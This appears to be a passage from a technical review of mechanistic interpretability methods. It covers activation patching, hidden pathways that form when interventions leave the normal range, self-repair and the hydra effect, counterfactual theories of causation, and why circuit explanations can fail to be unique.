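That result depends on using the shortened vector. Makelov and colleagues define patching along a direction of length 1, and rescaling the vector to that length eliminates the loss of effect, because the patched activation becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss worse. But the diagonal also passes the rescaled test, since removing its disconnected part leaves a vector that points the same way. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test cannot identify the genuine direction in this network, although their calculation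 doesn't show that the test rejects that direction.

They also argue that the toy network has more than one correct explanation, because it can be rewritten as computing x − x + x, and either positive copy could count as the one that reaches the output. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network, but reply that rewriting a transformer this way would mix activations from an MLP layer with those in the residual stream, even though different kinds of component seem to do different jobs.

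Wu and colleagues' other objections concern the language-model experiments. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They report interchange intervention accuracies (IIA) of around 85% in their earlier work on Alpaca. When they repeated the search in GPT-2, they got almost the same results as Makelov and colleagues, with an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer.

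They also consider the logit difference a misleading score. A patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 cuts the logit difference by about 50% but hardly changes the model's behaviour. That is true when the model is almost undecided. On this task, however, the average logit difference is about 3.5, so the model favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and a reduction of 46.7% would bring this down to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that several components usually contribute to a signal, so one that supplies half of the change needed to flip the answer is still important.

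The objection is stronger against the experiment on facts. The researchers learned a separate direction for each pair of facts and did not test it on other facts, a design that Wu and colleagues would not endorse. A direction trained to turn "Paris" into "Rome" on one pair of prompts is evidence only for the trivial algorithm "return the source's answer", and there may be many such directions.

Some researchers defend interventions because they help with prediction and control. In work on causal abstraction, these researchers judge an algorithm by how well it lets them control the model's behaviour through the activations aligned with the algorithm's variables. If the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%, they consider the algorithm a faithful explanation of how the network behaves under the interventions tested. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes this as a pragmatic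 standard and suggests that the dispute over interventions is resolved once both sides state what they want from an explanation.

Whether to call a direction illusory depends on the aim. Any direction that works reliably is good enough for steering, but the claim that a network represents equality, for instance, is about its normal computation, so control alone does not establish it. Neither paper answered the empirical question of how often a search finds a direction that works well by a route the model does not normally use. The MLP direction in GPT-2 had too little control over the model's answers to count as a success by Wu and colleagues' standard.

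### How often interventions leave the normal range

The toy network also shows that an off-distribution activation can be harmless. Its first and third neurons are equal on every input, so no input could produce the activation (1, 0, 5). But no later part of the network uses the first neuron, and the patch still affects the output through the network's normal pathway.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, investigated how common such departures are and when they matter. They begin with a geometrical argument. Suppose a network's normal activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are normal, but patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes avoid this problem, so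 researchers who patch individual neurons often enough will almost always produce some abnormal activations.

Grant and colleagues then measured how far interventions move activations from normal ones in language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. The three methods tested were adding the average difference between two groups of activations, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and distributed alignment search (DAS). They compared sets of activations using the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. With each method, the distance between altered and normal activations was greater than the distance between two sets of normal activations. They emphasise that this doesn't invalidate the methods.

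A change to an activation is harmless for most purposes if later weights map it to zero. It can also be harmless if later layers use only part of the information in a variable. For example, if their output depends only on whether a number is positive, changing it from 2 to 7 makes no difference, even if 7 never normally occurs with the rest of the activation.

The harmful cases involve what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways. In one example, a network puts an input in class A if any of three later units is active. Normal activations in class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those in class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and is active only if the result is positive, which it never is for these four activations. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B activation gives (0.5,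 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the third unit's value to 0.5. The network now answers A, as intended, but only because of a unit that it never normally uses. Adding the same vector to the other class B activation also changes the answer to A, but through a unit that class A inputs do activate, and success rates alone would not distinguish the two cases.

A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, the altered activation produces class A in most contexts, but a third class when a separate context variable is between 0.75 and 1. Normally, that variable would have to exceed 1 to produce the third class. A researcher who tested the intervention only in other contexts would miss this effect.

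To reduce these risks, Grant and colleagues add a penalty when training DAS. For each intervention, they collect normal activations in which the algorithm's variables have the values that the intervention is supposed to produce. With h* for the average of these activations and ĥ for the patched activation, the penalty is:

L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

The cosine measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. Training minimises L_DAS + εL_CL, where ε weights the penalty. On the Alpaca task, a small ε reduced the distance from normal activations without lowering the IIA. In a small artificial network, using a modified version of the penalty alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the IIA was above 99% in both cases. The resulting alignments also worked better on classes left out of training. But the penalty reduces both harmless and harmful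 departures from normal activations, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller departure can still activate a hidden pathway.

Some researchers now routinely check for abnormal activations. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score responses during training, flags a patched activation if it is more than two standard deviations from the normal average, and labels the patch harmful if the patch also has at least a tenth of the original effect. This rule would label the patch that produced (1, 0, 5) harmful, although it worked by the normal route.

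*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a more informative check on Gemma 3. The interventions kept activations within their normal range of variation, and similar changes at the next token position had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence. This is good evidence that the effect didn't come from general disruption, but a hidden pathway might respond to changes at one position and not the other.

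### Planting hidden pathways to test the detectors

To evaluate such checks, researchers need to know which interventions worked for the wrong reason. To create known cases, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models: GPT-2 small, two Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway unit stays at zero until the input to a later layer goes further in some direction than it does on any of the test prompts, so the pathways don't change the models' answers on those prompts. An intervention worked by the wrong mechanism if it produces the expected answer but the answer changes back when the researchers switch off the pathways.

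Liu and Chen planted four types of pathway. The first consists of new units that are normally silent, the second drives a single existing neuron, and the third spreads its influence over 64 neurons. The fourth uses 128 neurons but keeps each within its normal range, so only the combination is abnormal. They tested about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject and choosing between "he" and "she".

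The table shows how well some detectors separated wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. Each score is the probability that the detector ranks a wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover all four models and both tasks.

| Detector | First three types of pathway | Every neuron in its normal range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest normal activation, where the researcher intervenes | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
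| Distance in standard deviations, where the researcher intervenes | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| How unusual later activity is | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
| Effect of returning later neurons to their normal ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |

Distance at the intervention site often did worse than guessing, so successes that used the wrong mechanism tended to look more normal than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the decision through a hidden pathway, while the normal route often requires a larger change. The measure in the second row is the kind that *reward-lens* uses, and its performance varied greatly between models and tasks.

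The best detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, is itself an intervention. The researcher records each later neuron's range on ordinary prompts that produce the same answer, then repeats the patched run while holding every neuron within its range. If the logit difference falls from 6 to 1 and the typical difference on ordinary prompts is 4, the contribution is (6 − 1)/4 = 1.25. This tests whether the decision depends on the unusual activity, which explains why it did better than measuring how unusual the activity was.

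The high scores in the first column are partly due to the design, because those pathways push individual neurons outside their normal ranges, which is what the detector corrects. When every neuron stayed in range, the detector scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. Moving later activity towards nearby normal combinations before applying the ranges raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 for the Pythia models on both tasks and for Qwen on verb agreement. Qwen's score on pronouns stayed at chance, and Liu and Chen consider the problem unsolved.

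They also tested whether DAS would find the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on pathways of the first three types. On verb agreement in GPT-2, where the normal signal is strong, the share was at most about 7%, but it was higher in the larger models. A high IIA is therefore weak evidence about normal computation if an easier hidden pathway exists.

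On the pronoun task in GPT-2, adding a penalty for unusual later activity reduced the share of DAS's successes due to planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%, while DAS still succeeded on 87% to 89% of examples. But when the researchers barred DAS from the directions the model normally uses, the penalty did not help. DAS succeeded less often, and almost all of its remaining successes still came from planted pathways.

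### Suspect successes in unmodified models

The planted pathways don't measure how often the problem occurs, so Liu and Chen applied their best detector to the four original models. They also added the indirect object task for all but the smaller Pythia model. They counted a success as suspect if its hidden-pathway contribution was above 1. For ordinary patching, standard DAS and adding average differences, at most 0.8% of successes were suspect in any model and task.

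They then prevented DAS from using the direction it had originally found and the direction in which activations varied most. In Pythia-6.9B, this restricted search still succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task, and none of its 2,232 successes was suspect. In GPT-2, a restricted search on the indirect object task produced 210 successes, none of them suspect. Most likely, these models spread the relevant information over more directions than the researchers had excluded, as Wu and colleagues' account would predict.

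In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of the restricted search's 154 successes on verb agreement (about 32%) were suspect, as were 10 of 71 on pronouns and none of 206 on the indirect object task. All the suspect cases involved the final token, where ordinary patching produced no suspect cases and standard DAS produced 2 in 808 successes. The restricted search's suspect cases depended on normally active neurons that the intervention had pushed beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates, because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model. Later layers may also react when the researcher restricts earlier neurons, which could exaggerate those neurons' contribution.

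The low rates elsewhere are evidence against only some kinds of hidden pathway. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes of the first three types, but at most 2.6% of those in which every neuron stayed in its normal range. The detector also covers only MLP neurons at the final position, so it could miss a pathway that runs through attention or another token.

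Liu and Chen also intervened only on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had found a direction that passed their checks. The original illusion was inside an MLP layer. Even if Liu and Chen had intervened there, their detector would probably have missed it, because the name movers would have received roughly the signal that a real change of position produces, and later neurons could have stayed within their normal ranges.

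On this evidence, ordinary patching of the residual stream seldom succeeds by pushing individual neurons outside their normal ranges, at least in these models and on these simple tasks. The problem is more serious for directions found by optimisation, especially inside MLP layers or after researchers have excluded the model's main signal. A high success rate for these directions should not count as evidence of normal computation until researchers have checked how the intervention produces its effect. No detector yet reliably finds abnormal combinations of normally active neurons, so researchers do not know how often unmodified models reach the right answer through them.

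## Can a component matter when removing it changes nothing?

Redundancy can make a component look unimportant even when it normally helps produce a behaviour. This is the opposite of the mistake that hidden pathways can cause, where a component looks responsible for a behaviour it doesn't normally produce. The three name mover heads in GPT-2 small normally write the right name to the output, but when Wang and colleagues ablated all three, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

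### Two rocks and a bottle

In 1748 David Hume described a cause as something without which its effect would not have occurred, and in 1973 David Lewis turned this idea into a formal theory. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that interpretability researchers have inherited two problems from this theory. The theory misses a cause when something else would have produced the same effect without it. Also, when each event in a chain depends on the one before it, the last event may still not depend on the first.

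The usual example of the first problem has Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle. In overdetermination, both rocks hit at the same moment and either would have shattered the bottle alone, so the shattering depends on neither throw. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, but Billy's would have shattered it if she hadn't thrown.

Lewis counted one event as a cause of another if a chain of dependences connects them, even if the second does not depend directly on the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, he later revised the theory fairly radically because of doubts about how it treats preemption.

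Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl took a different approach in 2001. In the simplest version of their definition, which Halpern (2015) set out in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and the outcome both occur.
2. For some other value x′ and some set of variables W, the outcome would not have occurred if X had been x′ while the variables in W kept their actual values.
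3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

If W is empty, the second condition is Lewis's test. The table applies the definition to the case in which Suzy's rock arrives first.

| Change | Suzy's rock hits | Billy's rock hits | Bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No | Shatters |
| Suzy doesn't throw | No | Yes | Shatters |
| Suzy doesn't throw, and Billy's rock still doesn't hit | No | No | Survives |
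| Billy doesn't throw | Yes | No | Shatters |

Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so under the definition we can hold that fact fixed. If we then remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle shatters without it whichever facts we hold fixed. If both rocks hit the bottle at the same time, the cause is the pair of throws, and each throw is part of it.

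Earlier versions of the definition also allowed W to take values it never had. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) adopts the 2015 version for neural networks because that version doesn't count a variable as a cause if it would be one only in a situation that never arose. Halpern says he knows no way to prove a definition of causation right, and philosophers still propose rivals. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that their analysis handles more of the standard puzzle cases than any account that tests for dependence while holding other things fixed.

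### The hydra effect

Language models contain something like Billy's rock. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 prompts about facts. It measured each layer's direct effect, which is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's preferred token. It then measured how much the same logit changed when the layer was ablated and the later layers recomputed. For most layers, ablation lowered the logit by less than the direct effect. It would be expected to lower it by at least that much, because ablation also deprives later layers of information.

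Later layers had partly made up for the loss. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more. They named this the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, also lowered it less when the attention layer that had promoted that token was ablated. In the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

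McGrath and colleagues use a toy network to show that erasure and self-repair are different mechanisms. Let u be the input, x a component that normally equals u, and y = x + f the output. In the erasure network, f = −x, so f cancels x and y is always 0. In the self-repair network, f is 0 when x equals u, and u otherwise. If the input is 4, ablating x by setting it to 0 leaves y at 0 in the erasure network and at 4 in the self-repair network. The ablation changes neither output, even though x normally supplies the self-repair network's entire output.

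Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same behaviour when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up for the other 0.3, an effect called self-repair. Many of the later heads in several model families showed self-repair when ablated. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss, so the correct token's logit rose when the head was removed.

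The best-studied example is still the indirect object circuit. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed GPT-2's three name movers, and the logit difference fell by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. The eight backup name movers increased their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. The researchers then repeated the ablation while holding the backups at their ordinary outputs so that they couldn't respond, which is the kind of test Halpern's definition requires. This time the logit difference fell by 0.85.

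Halpern's definition applies to outcomes that either occur or don't, so a researcher has to choose one. Suppose the outcome is an average logit difference above 2. Removing the name movers does not prevent this outcome, but removing them while holding the backups fixed does, so the name movers are at least part of its cause. If the outcome is instead that the model prefers the right name, this experiment does not show that they are a cause, because the average difference stays well above 0.

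### Backup or side effect?

Some self-repair involves no backup at all. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the final residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head often makes the stream shorter, so everything left in it counts for more. With S for the divisor before the ablation and S′ for the divisor after it, Rushing and Nanda show that, if no later component responds:

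change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as rough. The size of the problem depends on the ablation method. For one head in a small Pythia model, replacing its output with zeros reduced the norm of the residual stream on every token they examined, while replacing it with values from other text did so on 91% of tokens.

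Researchers can check for this by keeping the divisor at its original value. When Gong and colleagues did so, GPT-2's backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance, so rescaling does not explain most of the increase.

It is harder to tell whether a backup switches on or an opponent lets go. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like repair is usually the second. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these core neurons by a dose λ, where 1 is its normal value, 0 is neutral between true and false, and −1 is the value for the opposite answer. They found that the contribution of a later unit r was close to a straight line:

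Eᵣ(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣλ

Suppose that own is 1 and γ is −2. The unit contributes −1 in the normal model, 1 when the core is neutral and 3 when the core favours the wrong answer. The unit counteracts the core even in the normal model, and would respond to a small change in the core's signal as well as a large one. A researcher who compared only the first two values might mistake it for a backup that had activated. A true backup's contribution would stay flat until the core's signal had fallen far enough, and then rise.

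Of the 81 later units that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the core. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contribution at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. On the indirect object task, seven of the ten GPT-2 heads they could test also fitted a line, and all seven opposed the signal. The team therefore rejects the idea of a dormant backup.

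This is good evidence that some repair is a permanent counterweight, but it doesn't establish the general claim. The researchers chose the 81 units because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth, and tested them on only one task. A smooth curve might also fit the intermediate doses. They found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The two figures may not be comparable, because swapping one answer's signal for the other's doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream as removing a head does.

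Holding the later units fixed does not show whether they are backups or counterweights. In the toy erasure network, setting x to 0 while keeping f at −4 changes y from 0 to −4, so x appears to matter there too. Gong and colleagues' experiment therefore shows that the backup heads' response preserves the answer, but not whether those heads replaced the removed component's contribution or stopped counteracting it.

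Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found that the heads labelled as backups respond differently when the name movers are ablated. They patched each head with activations from corrupted prompts and measured the damage, once with the name movers intact and once with them ablated. One backup's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Another went from hurting the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. Three others had almost the same effect in both conditions, although Wang and colleagues had classified them as backups because of their direct effects.

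Repair may also be an accident of putting the model in a state it was never trained for. Rushing and Nanda take this possibility seriously, and say they assumed models were repairing themselves on purpose until they discovered the role of rescaling. They also report evidence that at least some backups have a real function. On more varied text, the backup name movers sometimes copy names without any ablation. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can do the same job and that the first to do it signals to later ones that the job is done, so if a researcher removes the first head, a later one does the job instead. However, heads that perform more basic operations, such as induction heads, did not seem to have such substitutes.

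### The hiker and the boulder

Mueller's second problem concerns chains of causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Ducking depended on the boulder and survival depended on ducking, but survival did not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Lewis's definition counts a chain of dependent steps as causation, so it awkwardly implies that the boulder caused the hiker to survive.

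A component's effects on a network's output can cancel out. Let B = A, D = −A and output = B + D. Changing A changes B, and changing B alone changes the output, but changing A leaves the output at 0. A circuit search that keeps only components with an effect on the output would drop A, so the resulting circuit would not explain where B's value comes from.

Mueller cites conditions under which dependence does carry through a chain from A to B to the output. One sufficient condition is that A can produce every value of B and B lies on every path from A to the output. He expects this to be rare when B is a neuron or attention head, because each has many inputs and many paths bypass it. The whole residual stream could serve as B, but it is too large to interpret.

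Mueller's example from a real model is a circuit that continues numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Marks and colleagues had found the circuit by looking for sparse autoencoder features that affect the predicted token. It included a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing leading into that feature. Mueller ran the search again, looking for features that affect the layer 3 feature's activation instead of the predicted token. He found features in the first layer that respond to particular numbers, then features for lists of numbers, then features for increasing sequences. A parallel chain went from features for commas to features for commas within lists of numbers.

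The new features make the layer 3 feature much easier to understand, and suggest that it is mainly about numbers rather than sequences in general. They don't show how often an earlier feature affects a later one that affects the output, yet has no effect on the output itself. The earlier features' effects on the output may have been too small to pass the original search's threshold, rather than cancelling out. The search also found features for numbers inside citations, which Mueller thinks may reflect the text he used more than how the model continues a sequence.

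### The cost of looking harder

Ablating components together can reveal redundancy that single ablations miss, but testing every combination is impossible even in a small model. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ (2¹⁴⁴) subsets in total. Each additional component doubles the number of subsets.

Gong and colleagues avoid most of this computation by starting from a known set of heads. They measure each remaining head's effect with that set present and with it removed, then rank the heads by how much the effect increases. For three name movers and 141 other heads, this takes 284 evaluations. The method had a 94% chance of ranking a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. In other circuits and behaviours, the ranking agreed only weakly with measured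 repair, with an average rank correlation of 0.12. The method also needs a known set to remove. If two components are fully redundant from the start, removing either one alone has no effect, so single removals can't identify that set.

The result of a joint ablation also depends on which other components are active. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads push the output toward the correct name when the circuit is present, but toward the wrong name when it is absent.

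Testing in both directions takes far fewer experiments, only twice as many as testing in one. Corrupting one component can miss redundant inputs that restoring it would reveal, as the earlier example of AND and OR gates showed. In GPT-2, restoring one name mover in the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.58, while corrupting it in the clean run lowered the difference by only 0.29. This head ranked first of the 144 when tested by restoring and twelfth when tested by corrupting. But eight of the nine heads that help detect the repeated name fell outside the top 26 when tested by restoring, because these heads have little effect unless others are also working.

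Chen, Yang and colleagues therefore run a circuit search in each direction and combine the results (*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, 2025). If only the restoring search finds an edge, they classify it as part of an OR gate. If only the corrupting search finds it, they classify it as part of an AND gate. The two searches must be equally strict, or they will misclassify some edges whose effects simply add. Single-component tests in both directions can still miss more complicated redundancy, as they did in the four-component networks described earlier.

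To find missing steps in a chain, one can repeat the search with internal components as targets, as Mueller did. Each target requires another search, which adds components that may have nothing to do with the behaviour. Mueller recommends keeping some of these local causes and using varied prompts to eliminate those that matter only for a particular kind of text.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit for an outcome among everything that contributed to it. Imagine adding the components to the network one at a time. A component's Shapley value is the average change it makes when it joins, taken over every possible order. With v(S) for the score when only the components in S are working, and n for the number of components:

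φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S that does not contain i. For an OR gate with two inputs, whichever input joins first changes the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so both get credit, with a value of ½ each. However, the inputs to an AND gate also get ½ each, so we cannot use the values to tell redundancy from joint necessity. If we add or remove only the throws, Suzy and Billy also get ½ each, even when only her rock hits the bottle.

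Gong and colleagues cite Neuron Shapley, a method that averages a neuron's effect over many sets of other neurons. Calculating this average exactly requires the score for every subset, but estimating it from a sample of subsets is feasible. The average doesn't show which set a component was backing up.

### What redundancy leaves standing

These problems are reasons not to infer that a component wasn't responsible just because removing it changed nothing. A redundant component can still be causally responsible, and researchers can reveal this by holding its substitutes fixed or removing them too. Mueller considers other theories of causation but still prefers the counterfactual one. Researchers can run almost any counterfactual they like on a neural network, though it is difficult to run as many as they would need.

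It is uncertain how much single-component tests miss in practice. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the hydra effect as overdetermination, whereas Mueller treats it as preemption. He reported in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He thinks parallel components usually add to each other's effects, so each can be detected. Rushing and Nanda similarly argue that a search should still find most of the important components, because self-repair is usually partial and a few components matter far more than the rest. Mueller replies that networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case the omissions would be systematic.

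Redundancy undermines the idea that a component is equally important whatever the rest of the network is doing. McGrath and colleagues wonder whether the responsible component is the one that has the effect in the intact network or the one that compensates after ablation. The answer depends on the researcher's purpose. A researcher who wants to explain why GPT-2 favoured "Mary" on an ordinary prompt should start with the name movers, but one who wants to stop it from doing so also has to keep the backups from compensating.

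## Does the evidence single out one circuit or one algorithm?

When either of two components is enough to produce a behaviour, several different circuits can reproduce it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. The network has one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is A OR B, so it always equals X.

A researcher could test each possible circuit by setting everything outside it to 0. With B at 0, the output is still A, which equals X, so the circuit {A} is perfectly faithful. {B} is faithful for the same reason, and {A, B} is faithful because it leaves nothing to ablate. Only the empty circuit fails, because it outputs 0 even when X is 1.

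Preferring smaller circuits rules out {A, B} but leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. No preference that treats A and B alike can break this tie, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

Interventions on single components do settle the matter. When X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1. If {B} were the whole circuit, the network would output 0, because A would not affect the output.

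| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit {A} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit {B} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit {A, B} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only {A, B} matches the network in every column. Setting A to 1 is an interchange intervention, because 1 is the value A has on the other input. The completeness criterion would also rule out {A}, just as it ruled out the circuit with only one of two redundant chains.

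Running more tests on candidate explanations can rule some out but never add any. So if at least one candidate passes every test, a researcher can't make the explanation unique by using fewer tests. Choosing which interventions to add is hard because a redundant pathway in a large network may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal it.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

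In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues looked for the same problem in trained networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, including (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y) and (x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x). These two have different intermediate steps, so they are different explanations of how the network computes XOR.

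The researchers first ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then worked out which logic gates the neurons in each circuit could be computing. A neuron's activations often fit more than one gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.9 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are 1. The neuron is an OR gate if any activation above 0.5 counts as 1, and an AND gate if only activations above 1.5 do. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

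They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could carry the intermediate values. They found 159 alignments with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, including some for each algorithm. A perfect IIA for one algorithm therefore does not rule out the same score for a rival.

These numbers partly overstate the disagreement. The 85 circuits include the whole network, and some of the others may just be smaller circuits with unneeded neurons added. But the numbers also leave out interpretations in which several neurons together carry the value of one gate, which the researchers did not consider. They report that choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good enough reason to reject a completely different account.

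As the number of neurons in each hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. The researchers left out networks for which they found no explanation. They searched only circuits that omitted more than 30% of the network, so the true number of circuit interpretations is higher. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

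Training a network on more tasks had the opposite effect. With three neurons in each hidden layer, the number of explanations fell significantly as the network went from computing one logic gate to computing four, with no clear change between four and six. Presumably a network with more tasks has less spare capacity. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which learn a huge number of tasks, but they are also much larger, and these experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

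Méloux and colleagues also trained a somewhat larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its early layers had 128 neurons each, but its final section was small enough to search, and they found 3,209 working circuits there. Joining any of these to all the earlier layers gives a circuit that works for the full network, so the full network has at least 3,209 working circuits. This network is still much simpler than a transformer. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in large models, but think anyone who believes it does should show why.

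Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, had already called the existence of several circuit descriptions for one behaviour perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery. They meant descriptions that differ because researchers carry out the analysis differently, as in Mahale's comparison. In the XOR experiments, all the competing explanations met the same fixed set of criteria, so agreeing on a method would not have singled out one explanation.

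### The triviality theorem

The XOR search covered a limited range of alignments, in which groups of neurons stand for the variables of an algorithm. Distributed alignment search (DAS) allows more, because it can rotate a layer's activations first. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues considered what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that a perfect alignment then exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that meets five conditions:

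1. It is possible to list all the inputs in order, as one could list all finite strings of text.
2. No two inputs produce identical activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, and for every possible answer, there is some activation that would make the rest of the network give that answer.
4. The network is large enough for each variable in the algorithm to have its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
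5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable for language models. They prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights will almost certainly give every input its own activations. A model that cannot produce every word in its vocabulary would violate the condition about possible answers, but such models seem to be rare.

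A simplified version of the proof uses a layer with two neurons. Suppose a researcher wants to show that this layer carries L, the variable in the hierarchical equality task that is true if the first two objects match. The researcher numbers the inputs and chooses a map that translates the activation on input n into (n, n), which is possible because every input produces a different activation. The first coordinate stands for L. To find the value of L in an ordinary run, the researcher reads n from the first coordinate and looks up whether the first two objects in input n match.

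The researcher transplants L from input 3 into a run on input 2. The translated activation becomes (3, 2), which no ordinary input produces, so the researcher can choose what it translates back into. The researcher computes the algorithm's answer with L from input 3 and everything else from input 2, then picks an activation that makes the rest of the network output that answer. The third condition guarantees that such an activation exists. Because activations are real numbers, there are enough of them for each such mixture to have a different one, which keeps the map reversible. Repeating the procedure layer by layer completes the alignment.

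The same method would work for any algorithm that gives the right answers, including one that stores the identity of the first object. Whoever builds the map puts the algorithm's answers into it, so the perfect IIA is no evidence that the network computes L.

### Aligning networks that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could produce such maps by replacing the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network. They first tried this on a small network trained on the hierarchical equality task. With rotations, the IIA for the two equality relations dropped sharply in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments, but with the more flexible map it was nearly perfect in every layer. The earlier conclusion about where the small network computes the relations therefore depended on the kind of map.

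They then tried networks with random weights, which cannot do the task. The most complex maps still reached an IIA of over 80% on hierarchical equality. For the indirect object task, they used an algorithm whose one intermediate variable records whether the names in a sentence come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The IIA was close to 100% for randomly initialised Pythia models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters.

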